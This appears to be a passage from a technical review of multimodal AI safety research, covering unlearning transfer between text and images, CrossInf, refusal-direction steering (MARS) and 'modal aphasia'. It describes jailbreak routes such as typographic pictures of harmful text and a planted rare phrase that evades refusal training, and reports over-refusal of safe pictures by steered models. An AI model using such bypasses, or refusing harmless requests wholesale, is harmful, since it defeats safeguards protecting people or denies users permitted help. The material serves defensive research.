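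Newer assistants still handle harmful text better than harmful pictures. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the danger was stated in words, but to 53.3% when only the picture revealed it. In 37% of the 200 failures they inspected, the model seemed to overlook the risky object. In the other 63%, it took the object into account but raised no concern, so the concept had reached the language model without triggering a refusal.

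### Three ways to connect the image encoder

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested transfer in both directions on three assistants that pass pictures to the language model differently:

- **LLaVA-1.5** uses a small two-layer network to convert CLIP's patch vectors into the format of word vectors, then places them next to the words of the question.
- **InstructBLIP** first compresses the picture into 32 vectors with a module called a Q-Former, which uses attention to select what to pass on.
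- **IDEFICS** keeps the picture separate from the words. Extra cross-attention layers throughout the language model read from it, and learned gates control how much they add.

They used Chakraborty and colleagues' three-term loss and trained only the language model, with LoRA. To measure transfer from text to images, they trained on 1,500 written examples and tested on 500 pictures from FigStep, each of which shows a harmful request in writing. To measure transfer from images to text, they trained on 1,500 attacks with pictures and tested on 72 typed questions about 12 of the same topics.

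Balaji and colleagues report two automatic measures, the share of answers that LlamaGuard flags as unsafe and the share that contain none of 28 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The table gives both measures before and after unlearning.

| Assistant | Trained on → tested on | Flagged as unsafe | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | text → images | 33.8% → 0.4% | 85.6% → 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | text → images | 12.4% → 0.0% | 96.6% → 4.4% |
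| IDEFICS | text → images | 0.3% → 0.0% | 92.6% → 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | images → text | 36.1% → 13.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% |
| InstructBLIP | images → text | 15.3% → 2.8% | 95.2% → 3.1% |
| IDEFICS | images → text | 31.9% → 9.7% | 100.0% → 31.9% |

After text unlearning, LlamaGuard flagged fewer than 0.5% of the answers to pictures. However, the pictures contained writing, and an assistant that can read it receives much the same request as in its text training. The result is therefore little evidence about photographs that are harmful because of what they show. IDEFICS provides no evidence on this measure, because LlamaGuard flagged only 0.3% of its answers before unlearning.

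Image unlearning left more unsafe answers to typed questions, with rates of 13.9% for LLaVA, 9.7% for IDEFICS and 2.8% for InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues attribute this ranking to the modules that connect images to the language model. In their account, the bottleneck in InstructBLIP's Q-Former ties pictures closely to words, IDEFICS spreads the connection over many layers, and LLaVA's simple network lets the language model process pictures and words separately.

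This ranking is doubtful, partly because the three percentages correspond to only 10, 7 and 2 unsafe answers to 72 questions. InstructBLIP also started from a much lower rate. Unlearning removed 61% of LLaVA's unsafe answers, 70% of IDEFICS's and 82% of InstructBLIP's, a narrower spread than the final rates suggest. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the training for another experiment, IDEFICS ended at 1.4% instead of 9.7%, below InstructBLIP's 2.8%, while LLaVA ended at 16.7%. LLaVA was the worst both times, but the order of the other two is uncertain. There is also only one assistant of each design, so their image encoders and training data could explain the differences.

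The repeated training was part of a comparison of which component to train. Training only the image encoder or only the connecting module did not reduce unsafe answers to typed questions in any assistant, as one would expect, since a typed question gives those parts no picture to process. In IDEFICS, training only the cross-attention layers cut the share of harmful picture requests answered without a refusal phrase from 76.5% to 3.5%, but the share for typed questions stayed at 100%. The training blocked the topics where pictures enter the language model but did not change the language model's own knowledge.

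Training the connecting module and the language model together gave erratic results. It failed for InstructBLIP, which, according to Balaji and colleagues' table, still answered 88.5% of harmful picture requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 0.4% after training the language model alone. They nonetheless describe the two results as identical.

### How much pictures of writing bring back

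A typographic attack on CLIP changes the label it gives an image. In an assistant, the same weakness lets someone submit a request as an image of text. Balaji and colleagues retested the text-unlearned assistants on a new set of these images, which used 11 styles of wording and presentation where FigStep used one. They report that the attack recovered 58% to 69% of the harmful behaviours that unlearning had suppressed.

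That range is the share of answers without a refusal phrase. LlamaGuard flagged far fewer answers as unsafe, at 16.3% for LLaVA, 19.2% for InstructBLIP and 39.4% for IDEFICS. Neither measure gives a recovery rate, because the study has no results for the same pictures before unlearning. It also didn't test the same requests as typed text, which would show whether the pictures or the unusual wording caused the failures. The paper reports 90 pictures, but all six percentages fit whole numbers of answers out of 104.

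The phrase count overstates the attacker's success because it includes any answer without a stock refusal, even nonsense. One "success" against LLaVA was a statement that it didn't know, repeated seven times. LlamaGuard, by contrast, undercounts unsafe answers. In a blind comparison with three human annotators, it missed 49% of them overall and 74% of those from unlearned models. The 74% miss rate can't apply to every test, since the 39.4% of IDEFICS's answers that LlamaGuard flagged would then imply that more than 100% were unsafe. For LLaVA, the true share of unsafe answers to the new pictures is probably between 16.3% and 69.2%. The annotators confirmed that unlearning helps, finding that it reduced the share of unsafe answers in their sample by 36 percentage points.

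Even the lower figures are far above the rates of 0.4% or less on FigStep, so success on one style of picture doesn't carry over to others. Consistent with this, LLaVA's hidden states for harmful pictures changed little after text unlearning. Balaji and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.95 between the states before and after, where 1 means no change, although the share of harmful pictures answered without a refusal phrase fell from 86% to 1%. In all three assistants, most of the change was in the last layers. The unlearning seems to have changed what the assistants do with a harmful request much more than how they represent it. Balaji and colleagues did not run a relearning attack, which would test more directly what survived.

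### Training only selected blocks

Balaji and colleagues' remedy, CrossInf, restricts unlearning to the parts of the language model that seem to matter for both modalities. A block is one type of weight matrix in one layer, such as the query matrix in layer 15. LoRA adds two small matrices to each block, and for every example CrossInf records how large the loss gradient is for each of them. Let the rows of $G_f$ hold these pairs of numbers for $n$ examples from the forget set, and the rows of $G_c$ those for examples from the other modality. The block's score is

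$$S=\sum_{i,j}\Big|\big[G_c\,C^{-1}G_f^\top\big]_{ij}\Big|,\qquad C=\frac1n G_f^\top G_f+\lambda I.$$

CrossInf then trains only the $k$% of blocks with the highest scores, using the same loss as before. Scoring used 100 examples from the forget set and 50 from the other modality, and added less than 9% to the training time. The method therefore still needs some harmful examples in the other modality, although it never trains on them.

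The CrossInf score measures only the sizes of the text and image gradients, but to first order, a training step transfers if the two gradients point the same way. A block where they conflict can therefore score as highly as one where they agree.

After image unlearning with CrossInf, unsafe answers to typed questions fell from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA, and to zero for the other two assistants. Accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures stayed about the same for LLaVA and InstructBLIP. For IDEFICS it rose from 23.7% to 31.7%, whereas plain unlearning had cut it to 11.5%. IDEFICS's 9.7-point gain in safety is only slightly larger than the 8.3-point difference between its two runs of plain unlearning. LLaVA's gain is clearer, but only by LlamaGuard's measure, since the share of its answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. Balaji and colleagues show that some of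 these answers were loops of confused or repeated text, which are harmless but show the model breaking down on the topic rather than refusing it.

After CrossInf, LlamaGuard flagged none of the answers to the varied pictures of writing, except for 1.9% of LLaVA's when the method trained only a tenth of the blocks. The percentage of answers without a refusal phrase, shown in the next table, depended heavily on the share of blocks trained.

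| Assistant | Plain unlearning | CrossInf, share of blocks used in the main tests | CrossInf, best share for these pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 22.1% | 3.8% |

Balaji and colleagues highlight the last column, but a developer would have to choose a share before knowing which attack to expect. At the shares from the main tests, only IDEFICS improved clearly. Balaji and colleagues also compared different numbers of selected blocks but did not try random blocks, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the scores and how much from training less of the model.

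### Refusal directions found in text

A developer can also try to strengthen refusal without retraining. Earlier research on language models found that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls whether they refuse, and that suppressing it switches refusal off. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether such a direction, estimated only from text, also works for pictures. They averaged the hidden states at the end of written requests that the model refused, subtracted the average for requests it accepted, and scaled the result to a unit vector $\hat d$. The basic edit to a hidden state $h$ is

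$$\bar h=h+\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,$$

which amplifies whatever tendency is already there, towards refusal if $h\cdot\hat d$ is positive and towards acceptance if it is negative.

Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 were asked to caption pictures from ViSU, the dataset of paired safe and unsafe examples built for Safe-CLIP. With the edit, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers, so the direction derived from text carries some information about pictures. But the edit also made the models refuse many safe pictures. In the worst case, editing Gemma 3 at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of them.

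The cause is an offset similar to CLIP's modality gap. Hidden states for images have a large component along the refusal direction whether or not the image is safe. Suppose this component is 2.0 for a safe image and 2.6 for an unsafe one. With $\alpha=1$, the edit doubles them to 4.0 and 5.2, pushing both towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the offset by averaging the hidden states for randomly coloured images with no content. If that average has a component of 2.3, subtracting it leaves −0.3 for the safe image and 0.3 for the unsafe one, so the two now differ in sign.

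Their full method, MARS, edits only inputs whose component is positive after this subtraction. It picks the layer using text and the coloured images, so it needs no unsafe pictures. It also sets the strength automatically, and the formulas for this simplify to

$$\bar h=h+r\,\hat d,$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centred hidden state to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text and one for refused text. The push therefore doesn't grow gradually with the component. A harmless picture just above zero can get as strong a push as a clearly harmful one, so some over-refusal is to be expected.

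The table shows how often the assistants refused to caption safe and unsafe pictures. It also includes Molmo2, the assistant for which the correction mattered most.

| Assistant | Unedited: safe / unsafe | MARS: safe / unsafe | MARS without centring: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% / 18.2% | 1.3% / 43.3% | 4.0% / 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% / 14.2% | 2.2% / 78.5% | – |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% / 11.2% | 10.3% / 70.4% | 63.9% / 72.8% |
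| Molmo2 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 7.3% / 68.1% | 99.2% / 97.1% |

Centring made the text direction far more selective, although InternVL 3.5 still refused about one safe picture in ten. On a benchmark of college-level questions with images, MARS left the accuracy of these four models unchanged. The accuracy of a fifth model, Qwen3.5, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. This is a serious loss, although D'Incà and colleagues describe the model's over-refusal as modest. The direction also worked partly on video. When harmless prompts accompanied unsafe videos, Qwen3-VL's refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

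Xiao and colleagues had the same problem with a different direction. They took the average hidden state for harmful text that a model refused and subtracted the average for picture-based requests that it wrongly answered. Adding this direction made the model more likely to refuse risky pictures, but generally harmless ones too. The effect was most selective just before the layers that produce refusals, at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL. An edit there may help the model detect a risk rather than force it to refuse.

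Both methods change the model's behaviour while it runs and remove no knowledge from it.

### A concept with a second name

Some newer models use one language model to produce both words and pictures. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found that such models can draw things they cannot describe, and named this after aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the checked details wrong when it drew nine well-known film posters from memory, and 45% wrong when it described them in writing.

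In a more controlled test, Aerni and colleagues taught two open models to draw 600 invented people by name, changing only the weights of the language model. The portraits mostly had the right hair, eyes and accessories. The same models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about these features, even though the knowledge was in the weights that produce text.

To see what this could mean for safety, they used feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. They first trained one of the models, Janus-Pro, to draw feet when a prompt asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase that hardly appears online. Then they trained it, in text only, to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept other requests. The models refused 89% of requests with an ordinary word for feet, but only 24% of those with the rare phrase. Refusal rates varied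 widely across three training runs, but were always lower for the rare phrase. When the researchers skipped the written reply and started the picture directly, the models still drew feet, so the training had changed their replies without removing their ability to draw feet.

The gap between 89% and 24% could arise without any difference between modalities, because refusal training covered some names for a concept and missed another. A text-only model could fail the same way when a user types an unfamiliar code word. A useful control would be to teach the phrase through a written definition instead of pictures. If the model then refused, the way it had learned the phrase would explain the original failure. The experiment with invented people makes this explanation plausible, since a model that has only drawn a concept may be unable to connect its name with the words in the refusal training.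 The failure also resembles Textual Inversion in image generators, where a learned vector brings back an erased object under a name that the erasure didn't cover. Because Aerni and colleagues planted the phrase themselves, their test doesn't show how often ordinary training data creates such names.
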